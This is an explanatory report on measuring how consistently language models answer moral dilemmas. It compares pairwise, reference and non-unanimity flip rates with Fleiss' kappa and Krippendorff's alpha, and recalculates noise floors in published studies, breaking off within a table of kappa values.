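# Flip rates, agreement coefficients and entropy as measures of moral consistency in language models

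## What a moral consistency score is computed from

A moral consistency score measures how steadily a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) answers the same moral question when asked more than once. The answers often differ because these models choose their words partly at random. For example, a model may say that it was wrong to read a partner's private messages, then say that it was not when asked the identical question again. Rewording the question can also change the answer. Researchers score this variation with flip rates, agreement coefficients such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, or entropy. These measures are calculated in quite different ways, but all from the same table of answers.

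### Judging without an answer key

Most tests of language models, usually including tests of moral judgment, compare the model's answers with an answer key. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the model with a reference standard, such as the judgments of crowd workers or experts. In 28, they checked whether the model's judgments held steady over similar scenarios or repeated questions.

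Snoswell and colleagues think the field relies too heavily on answer keys. They argue that reasonable people disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. A researcher can still pool many people's judgments into one "correct" label, but different ways of pooling produce different labels, and nothing determines which way is right. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, conclude that where correctness is undefined, researchers cannot dismiss unstable answers as noise around a true value.

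A consistency test avoids the problem by comparing the model's answers with one another. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) develops this approach for tasks where humans cannot check the answers. If a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Otherwise at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although we cannot tell which. The same reasoning applies to legal decisions. In the paper's bail test, GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes.

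This argument does not fully carry over to ethics. Fluri and colleagues assume that a true answer exists and that we merely don't know it, which is doubtful for a hard dilemma. If "wrong" and "not wrong" are both defensible, a model that gives one answer on Monday and the other on Tuesday has perhaps made no mistake on either day. The fault is in giving both answers to the same case, because one person is blamed and another excused when nobody could point to a difference between their cases.

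In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) trace the requirement of consistency through three ethical theories that agree on little else. Deontology, which judges acts by rules, requires impartiality and rules that apply to everyone. Consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, requires a stable ranking of outcomes. Virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person acting, requires integrity. Snoswell and colleagues argue, more practically, that people can predict an agent that treats similar cases alike, and so can cooperate with it even if they don't share its views.

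Researchers agree less on whether wavering is a fault when the dilemma is close. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models 687 clear-cut scenarios ("Should I stop for a pedestrian on the road?") and 680 ambiguous ones ("Should I tell a white lie?"). Most models spread their answers over both options in the ambiguous scenarios, which the researchers interpreted as uncertainty that matched the difficulty of the question. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, are stricter. They accept that an unsure model may decline to act, but only if it declines every time, because a model that acts in half of the runs and holds back in the other half treats identical cases in opposite ways. The stricter view seems right for a model that gives advice or takes actions, since a person who asks once sees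 only one confident answer. A researcher who wants to know which questions are hard for a model can treat the spread as information rather than a fault.

Human moral judgments also waver. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites psychology findings that the smell of cinnamon rolls or the level of background noise can sway them. In the study's own experiments, irrelevant stories and pictures shifted language models' judgments by 30% or more in some cases. An imperfect score therefore does not by itself show that a model is less consistent than people. Showing that would require collecting the same table from people.

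Although inconsistency is evidence of a fault, a good consistency score is only weak evidence that a model judges well. A model that answers "wrong" to everything is perfectly consistent. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, produced a less extreme case when they trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, by rewarding it for moral arguments that the model itself judged better than its alternatives. After training, swapping the order of the two options changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous scenarios, down from 14.3%, but its judgment did not improve. In a test built on everyday quarrels, it sided with whichever party was telling the story about as often as before (44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3%), and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

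### The verdict table

A few terms will recur. A *dilemma* is one moral question, in whatever wording. A *run* is one reply from the model to one dilemma. A *verdict* is the answer category to which the researcher assigns that reply, for example "wrong" or "not wrong". The table has one row for each dilemma and one column for each run, and every cell holds a verdict. Here is a small one, with W for "wrong" and N for "not wrong":

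| Dilemma | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | W | W |
| 2 | W | W | N |
| 3 | N | N | N |
| 4 | W | N | N |

The model is steady on dilemmas 1 and 3. On dilemmas 2 and 4 it splits two to one.

The *verdict mix* is the share of each verdict across all of one model's dilemmas and runs. Six of the twelve cells above hold a W and six hold an N, so the mix is half W and half N. The mix alone doesn't measure consistency, because two rows of WWW and two rows of NNN would give the same mix even though the verdict never changes within a row. It matters because some scores use it to calculate how much agreement to expect from chance. Real mixes can be lopsided. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and offered the models five possible verdicts. They found that 55.6% of the verdicts on the original texts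 blamed only the other party.

The layout comes from the study of human raters, where each column holds one person's ratings of every item. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of language models that grade texts, treats repeated runs of one model as if they were several raters. The comparison is useful but a little loose. Human raters have their own habits, so we can meaningfully call the second rater harsh. When the columns are repeats of an identical prompt, "run 2" only shows the order in which the replies arrived, and we could shuffle the verdicts within any row without losing useful information.

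Columns can also be different wordings of the dilemma, in which case each column has a fixed meaning, so column 2 might always be the third-person version. Whether the columns hold repeats or rewordings is probably the most important thing to know about a table before interpreting any score computed from it.

Repeats isolate the model's randomness. Most providers offer a setting called temperature that controls how much chance enters the choice of words. Some variation remains even at zero, where the model should always take the most likely word. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), another study of models as graders, reports that lowering the temperature from one to zero cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining variation probably comes from rounding differences and the way the provider's servers batch requests.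 In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) put 100 moral scenarios to five models three times each, with their reasoning mode on and off. The two-way verdict varied on between 0 and 7 of the scenarios, depending on the model and mode, and some variation remained even at temperature zero.

Rewording a scenario can expose instability that repeating the same prompt misses. Libert and colleagues placed nine models in three simulated jobs, such as monitoring a factory with a chemical leak, where the model had to decide whether to take a particular action. They wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of stakes and ran every combination 100 times. In the worst case, a model's rate of acting differed by 99 percentage points between two paraphrases of one scenario at the same level of stakes, so it acted almost always under one wording and almost never under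 the other. A researcher who had repeated only one of those wordings 100 times would have seen nearly identical verdicts and concluded that the model was very steady.

When a test rewords a dilemma, somebody has to judge whether anything relevant has changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a model rewrite their Reddit conflicts in eleven ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites, and both found the core conflict intact in every one. After trivial edits, such as an added remark about the weather, the models departed from their usual verdict 7.5% of the time, which is within the 4–13% of dilemmas on which their verdicts varied without any edit. After a change of narrative viewpoint, they departed from it 24.3% of the time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that a new viewpoint can subtly alter how deliberate an act seems, or how close the people in the story are. These things can matter morally,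 so some of the 24.3% may be a reasonable response to a slightly different case. Repeats of an identical prompt avoid this doubt and so give cleaner evidence, though they detect less inconsistency.

Each cell of the table holds a category, so a model's reply has to fit one. Many researchers instruct the model to choose from a fixed list. Others let it reply freely and sort the replies afterwards. Scherrer and colleagues note that this sorting can be done with matching rules, automatic clustering or another language model. Sorting adds errors, and a reply put in the wrong category can look like a change in the model's judgement. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked two people to sort 100 free replies into the five verdicts, the two chose the same category for only 66.1% of them. For 88.7% of the replies, they agreed on whether the reply blamed the narrator.

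The scores in this report are computed only from verdicts, and recording other parts of an answer can give a different result. Madur also asked each model to name the ethical theory behind its answer. Across the three runs, the theory changed on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model, while the verdict changed on 0 to 7. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, recorded the morally relevant features that eight models listed in a case, but not their verdicts. The content of the lists stayed much the same after the researchers added irrelevant material to the case. A model can apparently list the same considerations each time and still give different verdicts, or give the same verdict but name a different theory.

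### Two models to compare

Two invented models, also used in later sections, illustrate why it is difficult to turn such a table into one number. Both answer the same 100 dilemmas, each with two possible verdicts, and every run is independent of the others.

Model A's verdicts vary slightly on every dilemma. It outputs "wrong" with probability 0.95 on 90 of the dilemmas and 0.05 on the other 10, so over many runs about 86% of its verdicts will be "wrong".

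Model B always returns "wrong" for 40 of the dilemmas and "not wrong" for another 40. For the remaining 20, each answer is equally likely every time, so its verdicts are evenly split overall.

Real models have features of both. The instability that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured was uneven, like Model B's. No trivial edit changed the verdict in 59% of the conflicts, while verdicts that had originally blamed nobody changed in 54% of cases across all the rewrites. But researchers see only the verdicts from a limited number of runs, not the underlying probabilities. A fair coin lands the same way three times in a row one time in four, so with three runs about five of Model B's 20 coin-toss dilemmas would look settled.

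Model A is likely to repeat its answer to any question, but never certain to. For most questions, Model B always gives the same answer, but for a fifth of them its answer is no more reliable than a coin toss. It is not obvious which model should get the better consistency score, and the three families of score measure different properties of the table. A flip rate measures how often verdicts in the same row differ from each other or from a fixed reference verdict. Kappa, alpha and related coefficients measure how much more the verdicts within a row agree than would be expected by chance. Entropy measures how widely the verdicts in each row spread over the possible answers.

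## Flip rates: how often the verdict changes

Flip rates are the easiest consistency scores to compute and explain, but researchers count flips in different ways. Some compare each run with a fixed verdict, some compare runs two at a time, and some count the dilemmas on which the runs don't all give the same verdict. The same model can score 10%, 18% or 65% depending on the method.

### Three ways to count a flip

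Suppose a model answers a dilemma with "wrong" 90% of the time and "not wrong" 10% of the time, and each run is independent.

The *pairwise flip rate* is the chance that two runs on the same dilemma give different verdicts. Both runs are "wrong" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both are "not wrong" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The two runs therefore agree 82% of the time and differ 18% of the time. The same reasoning works for any number of verdicts: square each verdict's share, add up the squares, and subtract the total from one. A model's score is the average over its dilemmas. (One minus this score is the observed agreement from which kappa starts.)

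The *reference flip rate* is the share of runs that differ from a fixed reference verdict. If the reference is the most common verdict, here "wrong", the rate is 10%. Some researchers instead compare later runs with a single earlier run, which raises the expected rate to 18%, the same as the pairwise rate. The earlier run returns "wrong" 90% of the time, in which case a later run has a 10% chance of differing from it, and "not wrong" 10% of the time, in which case the chance is 90% (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18).

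The *non-unanimity rate* is the share of dilemmas on which at least one run differs from the others. If a model answers "wrong" with probability 0.9 on each independent run, three runs are all "wrong" with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and all "not wrong" with probability 0.001, so they disagree 27% of the time. The rate depends on the number of runs, because each extra run is another chance for a different verdict.

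| Score | Formula for one dilemma with verdict shares p₁, p₂, … | Result for a 90/10 dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise flip rate | 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …) | 18% |
| Reference flip rate, against the most common verdict | 1 − the largest share | 10% |
| Non-unanimity rate, n runs | 1 − (p₁ⁿ + p₂ⁿ + …) | 27% (n = 3), 41% (n = 5), 65% (n = 10) |

Non-unanimity equals the pairwise rate when there are two runs, and with enough runs it approaches 100% on any dilemma where the model has some chance of changing its verdict. The rate therefore means little unless the researcher also states the number of runs. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) put moral dilemmas to four models 100 times each, and only 302 of the 576 combinations of model and test case (52.4%) produced the same choice every time. Even a model that gave the same verdict 99% of the time would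 be unanimous over 100 runs only 37% of the time, so this result need not mean serious instability.

### Estimating the rates from a few runs

The formulas above use true verdict shares, which researchers have to estimate. For the pairwise rate, the safest method is to count pairs. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, give the formula for a non-moral task, but it applies to any categories. If n runs contain n₁ of one verdict, n₂ of another and so on, the share of pairs that agree is

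[n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)].

If five runs give four "wrong" verdicts and one "not wrong", 12 of the 20 ordered pairs of runs agree, so the pairwise flip rate is 40%. Squaring the observed shares instead gives 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 32%, which is too low because it also counts each run as agreeing with itself.

The reference rate has a similar problem when the reference is the most common verdict among the same runs, because each run helps to choose the verdict it is compared with. If a model's answer to a dilemma is a coin toss, half of all new runs will differ from any reference. But three quarters of the time, a set of three runs will split two to one, and the rest of the time all three will agree, so on average only 25% of runs differ from their own majority.

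*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral judgments about healthcare, ran 19 model configurations ten times per condition and recorded how often each gave its most common answer. This share is one minus the reference flip rate. The median across models was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. For questions with five options, the study compares this with a chance level of 20%. But a model picking among five options at random would give its most common answer in about 38% of ten runs on average, because one option always comes out ahead. The models are still well above chance, but by a smaller margin than if chance were 20%.

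Taking the majority verdict across repeated runs makes the result more stable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the study of models as graders, 11 runs were enough on average for the majority verdict to match that of 50 runs with 95% probability. The most variable questions needed 15.

With three runs per dilemma and two possible verdicts, the three scores are always in a fixed ratio. When a row splits two to one, one of the three runs departs from the majority, two of the three pairs of runs differ, and the whole row counts as non-unanimous. The four-dilemma table in the previous section has two unanimous rows and two split rows, so its reference rate is 17%, its pairwise rate 33% and its non-unanimity rate 50%. Because the ratio is fixed, all three scores rank models in the same order, even though the non-unanimity rate is three times the reference rate.

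### Models A and B

The two invented models from the previous section are examples where the true shares are known. Model A gives its usual verdict 95% of the time on every dilemma. Model B always gives the same verdict on each of 80 dilemmas, and on the other 20 it gives each of the two possible verdicts half the time.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise flip rate | 0.095 | 0.10 |
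| Reference flip rate, against the most common verdict | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Non-unanimity rate, 3 runs | 0.143 | 0.15 |
| Non-unanimity rate, 5 runs | 0.226 | 0.188 |
| Non-unanimity rate, 10 runs | 0.401 | 0.200 |

The two models have almost the same pairwise rate, but Model B's reference rate is twice Model A's. When a model's verdicts on a dilemma split 50/50, both rates are 50%. When they split 95/5, the pairwise rate is almost double the reference rate, because either of the two runs might give the minority verdict.

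Measured by non-unanimity, Model A looks slightly more consistent with three runs, but Model B looks clearly more consistent with five or more. Model B's rate can never exceed 20%, since only 20 of its dilemmas vary at all, while Model A has a small chance of changing its verdict on any dilemma and, with enough runs, will do so on all of them. The models are the same in every row of the table, and only the number of runs differs.

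The pairwise rate seems the best default for a model that gives advice. It is the chance that two people who bring the same dilemma to the model receive different verdicts, and its expected value does not depend on the number of runs. The reference rate is more useful when a researcher wants to know how often a single reply departs from the model's usual position. Non-unanimity can help researchers find dilemmas worth examining, but it is a poor way to compare studies.

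### The same name for different scores

Flip rates can understate how often a re-run would change the verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* defines its flip rate as the share of 50 runs that depart from the most common verdict, and reports an average of 13.6%. It concludes that "roughly one in seven evaluations would change if re-run". But the chance that a re-run changes the verdict is the pairwise rate, which is usually higher. Leaving ties aside, the pairwise rate would be 23.5% if every question had a 13.6% minority, and 13.6% only if every unstable question split evenly between two verdicts. The study's questions varied greatly in stability, so the true figure is probably between one in seven and one in four.

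Madur uses several scores in one paper. With its reasoning mode off, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the same verdict to both wordings of all ten paraphrased scenarios, so its pairwise flip rate was zero. In another test, each of ten scenarios had three versions with different demographic details, and the verdicts were not unanimous in three of the ten. That is a non-unanimity rate of 30%, but only 20% of pairs differed. Turning reasoning on changed the verdict on 8% of all scenarios, but Madur calculated this figure by comparing the majority verdict of three runs with that of another three. Using majorities hides much of the variation between runs. If a model gives one verdict 90% of the time and the other 10%, two single runs differ 18% of the time, while two three-run majorities differ only 5.4% of the time. Because the three scores are calculated differently, comparing them doesn't show which change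 affected the model most.

A flip rate between two wordings includes flips that would have happened without the change in wording. If a model answers "wrong" 90% of the time under both wordings, a single run of each will give different verdicts 18% of the time, even though the wording has no effect. Researchers therefore need to measure the *noise floor*, the flip rate when the prompt stays the same, using the same method.

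Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, compared single runs in English and Chinese on 847 Reddit dilemmas. Between 15.6% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 36.5% (Ernie 4.5) of verdicts differed between the two languages. Claude's share of verdicts against the narrator changed only from 42.7% to 44.8% because flips in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, so comparing overall shares alone would have missed most of the instability. Li and colleagues ran each condition once at temperature zero. Some random variation probably remained, but without repeated runs they could not estimate how many flips it caused.

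The right floor for a comparison of single runs is the flip rate in a pairwise retest. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measures this by resending identical prompts days or weeks later. The verdicts differed 2.5% of the time for a Claude Haiku model, 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14.4% for a model called Luna. Floors vary too much between models for a researcher to borrow one from another study.

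### How moral verdicts changed when the story was rewritten

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured both flips and a noise floor using 2,939 Reddit posts from January to March 2025, each at least 1,000 characters long. Four models, all since superseded, chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is not enough information. Each model judged every original post three times at a temperature of 0.4, and the most common verdict became the reference. The model then judged each of eleven rewrites once, and any verdict that differed from the reference counted as a flip.

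Three of the rewrites were surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Two changed the point of view. One kept the first person but dropped the forum's slang, and the other retold the story in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person". The remaining six were persuasion edits, such as adding a line that said the narrator's friends all agreed with them.

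| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion | Published noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

The overall flip rate was 12.4%, but that average depends on the mix of rewrites. Six of the eleven were persuasion edits and only two changed the point of view, so a different mix would have produced a different overall rate for the same models.

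The third-person version flipped the most verdicts, 27.3%, compared with 21.3% for the plainer first-person version. Original verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable. Across all rewrites, 8.9% of them flipped, compared with 29.8% of verdicts that blamed only the narrator and 50.6% of those that blamed everyone. A flip rate counts every change equally, whether the narrator goes from guilty to innocent or only starts to share the blame. Merging verdicts into broader categories would remove some of the milder flips.

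The persuasion edits need a different interpretation because they add information that might reasonably affect a judgment. If the narrator admits to having behaved this way before, a harsher verdict is not obviously a mistake. Some of the effects were still odd. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed no one, but all three blamed him when the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

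### Is 7.5% within the noise?

In the table above, the surface flips (7.5%) are below the average noise floor (8.3%), which fits Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's conclusion that they are largely noise, but the floor is too high for this comparison. The 7.5% is a reference flip rate, which measures how often one new run differs from the reference verdict. The 8.3% is a non-unanimity rate, the share of dilemmas on which the three original runs were not identical. Three runs have more chances to disagree with each other than one run has to differ from a reference.

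In another part of the paper, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models 100 unedited posts with three arrangements of the instructions: verdict first, explanation first, or the instructions moved to a separate system message. The verdicts differed between two arrangements 22.5% to 28.0% of the time, depending on the pair, with an average of 24.4%. The same verdicts give a higher rate, 35.2%, when a flip means that at least one of the three differed.

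A comparable floor would be the chance that a fourth run on the unedited post gives a different verdict from the majority of the first three. The paper does not report this, but its published figures are enough to calculate a range if nearly all the disagreements were two-to-one splits. That assumption seems safe, since the researchers excluded only 40 dilemmas because of three-way splits.

A fourth run would depart from the majority verdict of the first three at a rate between one third and two thirds of the published floor. The lower limit is one third because one run in three departs from the majority in a two-to-one split, and a fourth run, which didn't help determine that majority, would depart at least as often on average. The upper limit is two thirds because two of the three pairs of runs differ in such a split, and a fourth run should match the majority at least as often as it matches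 a single run, since the majority is more likely to be the model's usual verdict.

The 90/10 dilemma confirms the reasoning. Its three-run non-unanimity rate is 27%, which puts the chance that a fourth run departs from the majority between 9% and 18%. The exact chance is 12.2%. Where a model falls in the range depends on how its instability is distributed across dilemmas. Model A, whose verdicts vary slightly on every dilemma, would be near the bottom, and Model B, whose verdicts split 50/50 on a few dilemmas, would be at the top.

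| Model | Surface flips | Published floor | Recalculated floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% |
| All four | 7.5% | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% |

On this recalculation, surface edits change verdicts more often than repetition alone. The average flip rate of 7.5% is above the whole recalculated range, and every model except DeepSeek is above its own range. GPT-4.1 flipped roughly three to six times as often after a trivial edit as it would have without one. GPT-4.1 and Claude also exceeded their published floors, though the average across models doesn't show this. DeepSeek's 8.2% is inside its range, so its surface flips may be just noise.

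The excess is small, between 2 and 4.7 percentage points on average, but sampling error is unlikely to explain it, given about 35,000 verdicts on surface-edited posts. Adding an irrelevant detail flipped 8.1% of verdicts and changing a trivial one flipped 6.9%, so the excess does not come only from removing sentences, which might occasionally delete something important.

The correction strengthens the paper's main finding that point of view matters, since 24.3% is now further above the noise. It also changes the result for persuasion, because DeepSeek's persuasion flip rate (10.6%) is below its published noise floor but above the recalculated range. Researchers could replace the range with an exact figure by running the unedited posts a fourth time.

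### A floor measured the same way

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) avoided the mismatch in a test of medical decisions. They wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations that favour different values. In one, the parents of a very premature baby on a ventilator want treatment to continue, but some of the clinicians consider it disproportionate.

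To test the effect of phrasing, they isolated the phrases in each case that carried a value, such as a patient's stated preference. They reworded each phrase at five levels, changing from about 20% of the words to all of them. As a control, they reversed the meaning, so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged every version ten times at a temperature of 1.0.

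The researchers used the majority decision over ten runs of the unaltered case as the reference, leaving out even splits. The flip rate for each version, including the unaltered one, was the share of its ten runs that differed from that majority. The retest rate, for the unaltered case, was 3%. The average stayed below 9% at every intensity of rewording and rose to 23% when the researchers reversed the values. All three figures are reference flip rates with the same reference, so readers can compare them directly.

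Using the share of non-unanimous cases as the noise floor would have obscured this result. When a case has a majority but no unanimity, one to four of its ten runs differ from the majority, so an average of 3% of runs differing means that between 7.5% and 30% of the retested cases were not unanimous. With a floor of 30%, even the 23% for reversed values would have looked like noise.

The retest figure is still slightly too low because the reference verdict was taken from the unaltered runs, which makes them more likely to match it. This bias is largest when the verdict is close to a coin toss. If all of the instability came from such cases, the corrected figure would be about 4.5%. Chandak and colleagues found no significant difference between the reworded cases and the retest (p = 0.58), but their test compares ranks, which can miss a large change confined to a few cases when most flip rates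 are zero. Rewording may therefore have a small effect on these models, though much smaller than the effect of reversing what the patient wants.

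## Kappa and alpha: agreement beyond chance

A model can have a low flip rate even if its verdicts don't depend on the dilemma. Suppose a model returns "wrong" with probability 0.95 whatever the question is. Two runs on the same dilemma will differ 9.5% of the time, which is also Model A's pairwise flip rate. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha distinguish the two models by comparing the agreement within each row of the verdict table with the agreement expected from the overall verdict mix alone. The model that ignores the question scores 0, and Model A scores 0.61.

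### Fleiss' kappa, step by step

Joseph Fleiss introduced his coefficient in 1971 for groups of people who sort the same cases into categories. His example was six raters diagnosing 30 psychiatric patients. Moons and Vandervieren (2023), in *Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters Classifying Subjects into One-or-More (Hierarchical) Nominal Categories*, derive it from pairs of raters, and the same steps work for pairs of runs. Here is the four-dilemma table from the first section, with W for "wrong" and N for "not wrong":

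| Dilemma | Verdicts | Pairs of runs that agree | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W W W | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 2 | W W N | 1 of 3 | 0.333 |
| 3 | N N N | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 4 | W N N | 1 of 3 | 0.333 |

The observed agreement is the average of the last column, 0.667. This is one minus the pairwise flip rate of 33%.

The expected agreement depends on how common each verdict is overall. Half of the twelve verdicts are W and half are N, so two verdicts drawn at random from that mix are both W with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and both N with the same probability. They therefore agree half of the time. For any mix and any number of possible verdicts, the expected agreement is the sum of the squares of each verdict's overall share.

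Kappa is the agreement above this level, as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.667 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.33.

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at the level expected by chance gives 0. The score is negative if runs on the same dilemma agree less often than verdicts drawn at random. This can happen by accident in a small table, or when a change of wording tends to reverse the verdict.

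### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff developed alpha for content analysis, in which researchers sort texts or other material into categories. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For complete data with unordered verdicts, the observed disagreement is the pairwise flip rate, which is 0.333 in the table above.

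Alpha's expected disagreement differs slightly from kappa's. It is the probability that two verdicts differ when they are drawn from the table without putting the first one back. If the first is a W, 6 of the remaining 11 verdicts are N, so the two differ with probability 6/11 = 0.545. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.333/0.545 = 0.39, compared with a kappa of 0.33.

With n verdicts in the whole table, alpha's expected disagreement is always n/(n − 1) times kappa's. A little algebra then gives

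alpha = kappa + (1 − kappa)/n.

For the four-dilemma table, alpha is 0.333 + 0.667/12 = 0.389. The difference between alpha and kappa matters only in tiny tables. In Krippendorff's first example, where two observers classify ten items, alpha is 0.095 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.048. With 100 dilemmas and three runs each, the gap is less than 0.004 for any kappa above zero. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, recommend reporting only one of the two, because the second adds no evidence.

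The two coefficients can differ more when some answers are missing. Fleiss' formula needs the same number of verdicts in every row. Alpha's formula uses whatever pairs each row contains, weights them so that each verdict counts once, and drops any row with a single verdict. The result can be misleading if the gaps are not random. If the third run on dilemma 2, the N that disagreed with the other two, had been an unusable reply, the row would be W W and alpha for the table would rise from 0.39 to 0.67. A model that tends to refuse when it would otherwise have changed its verdict will therefore look more consistent than it is.

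Alpha can also give some disagreements less weight than others. In one of Krippendorff's examples, treating the categories as ranks raises alpha from 0.743 to 0.815.

A score from a small table is uncertain under either formula. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) shows that the usual estimate of alpha tends to be too low, and more so with more raters, and that the usual confidence intervals miss the true value too often in small samples. Rao and Callison-Burch advise estimating uncertainty by resampling whole items. In a verdict table, each item is a dilemma with all its runs, which should be resampled together because ten runs on one dilemma are weak evidence of how the model would behave on another.

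### When the columns have different verdict mixes

Cohen's kappa, published in 1960 for two raters, uses the same formula as Fleiss' kappa but calculates expected agreement from each rater's own mix of verdicts. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, compare the two methods with an example where two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They agree on 70. One person labels 30 utterances as statements and the other labels 40, so Cohen's expected agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa is 0.348. Pooling the two people's labels, as Fleiss' kappa does, gives a 35/65 mix, an expected agreement of 0.545 and a score of 0.341.

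The pooled version for two raters is an older coefficient, Scott's pi. Artstein and Poesio note that Fleiss extended Scott's coefficient to more raters but called the result kappa, which has confused people since. For two raters, alpha is Scott's pi plus the small-sample term, although James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes it as equivalent to Cohen's kappa. In Krippendorff's ten-item example, alpha is 0.095 and Cohen's kappa is 0.091.

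Cohen's kappa equals the pooled score when both columns have the same mix of verdicts, and is otherwise higher. The gap can be large when the columns come from two option orders. Suppose a researcher puts 100 dilemmas to a model twice, listing "wrong" first for the first column and "not wrong" first for the second. The model answers "wrong" both times on 30 dilemmas and "not wrong" both times on 20. On the other 50, it picks whichever option comes first. It therefore answers "wrong" on 80% of the dilemmas in the first column and 30% in the second.

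The two columns agree on half of the dilemmas. Fleiss' kappa is −0.01, so they agree no more than expected from the pooled mix of verdicts. Cohen's kappa is 0.19 because it uses each column's own mix, and the mixes differ so much that expected agreement is only 0.38. An ordinary correlation between the columns, which ignores the difference in mix altogether, is 0.33. Allowing for one person being harsher than another can make sense with human raters. Here the difference in mix is the inconsistency the researcher is looking for, so Fleiss' kappa is the better choice. A Cohen's kappa well above Fleiss' kappa is a sign that the verdicts shifted in one direction.

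There is no reason to use a separate mix of verdicts for each run when the prompt is identical. Cohen's kappa for the four-dilemma table, averaged over the three pairs of columns, is 0.40. It would be 0.33 if the verdicts on dilemma 4 had arrived in the order N N W, although the model's behaviour would be the same. Fleiss' kappa is 0.33 in either case. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) notes that Cohen's kappa assumes the same two raters throughout, whereas Fleiss' kappa allows different people to rate different items. Fleiss' kappa therefore suits repeated runs, whose order is arbitrary. The choice hardly matters in large tables, because the mixes of verdicts will be almost identical across runs.

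### What "chance" means for runs of one model

For a language model, the chance level is the agreement we would see if each verdict kept its overall frequency but did not depend on the dilemma. This follows Krippendorff's definition, in which alpha is zero when observers cannot distinguish among the items or assign values at random from the overall mix. That definition fits repeated runs of one model better than the idea of human raters guessing when they are unsure, because every run involves some randomness and none is a guess in the ordinary sense.

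Kappa can be rewritten to make this clearer:

kappa = 1 − (chance that two runs on the same dilemma differ) / (chance that two verdicts from anywhere in the table differ).

The numerator of the fraction is the pairwise flip rate, and the denominator depends on how much verdicts vary across the whole table. Kappa therefore measures how well verdicts can be used to distinguish dilemmas, and it is high when verdicts vary a lot between dilemmas and little within them.

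These are the long-run values for the two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| Share of "wrong" verdicts | 86% | 50% |
| Expected agreement | 0.759 | 0.500 |
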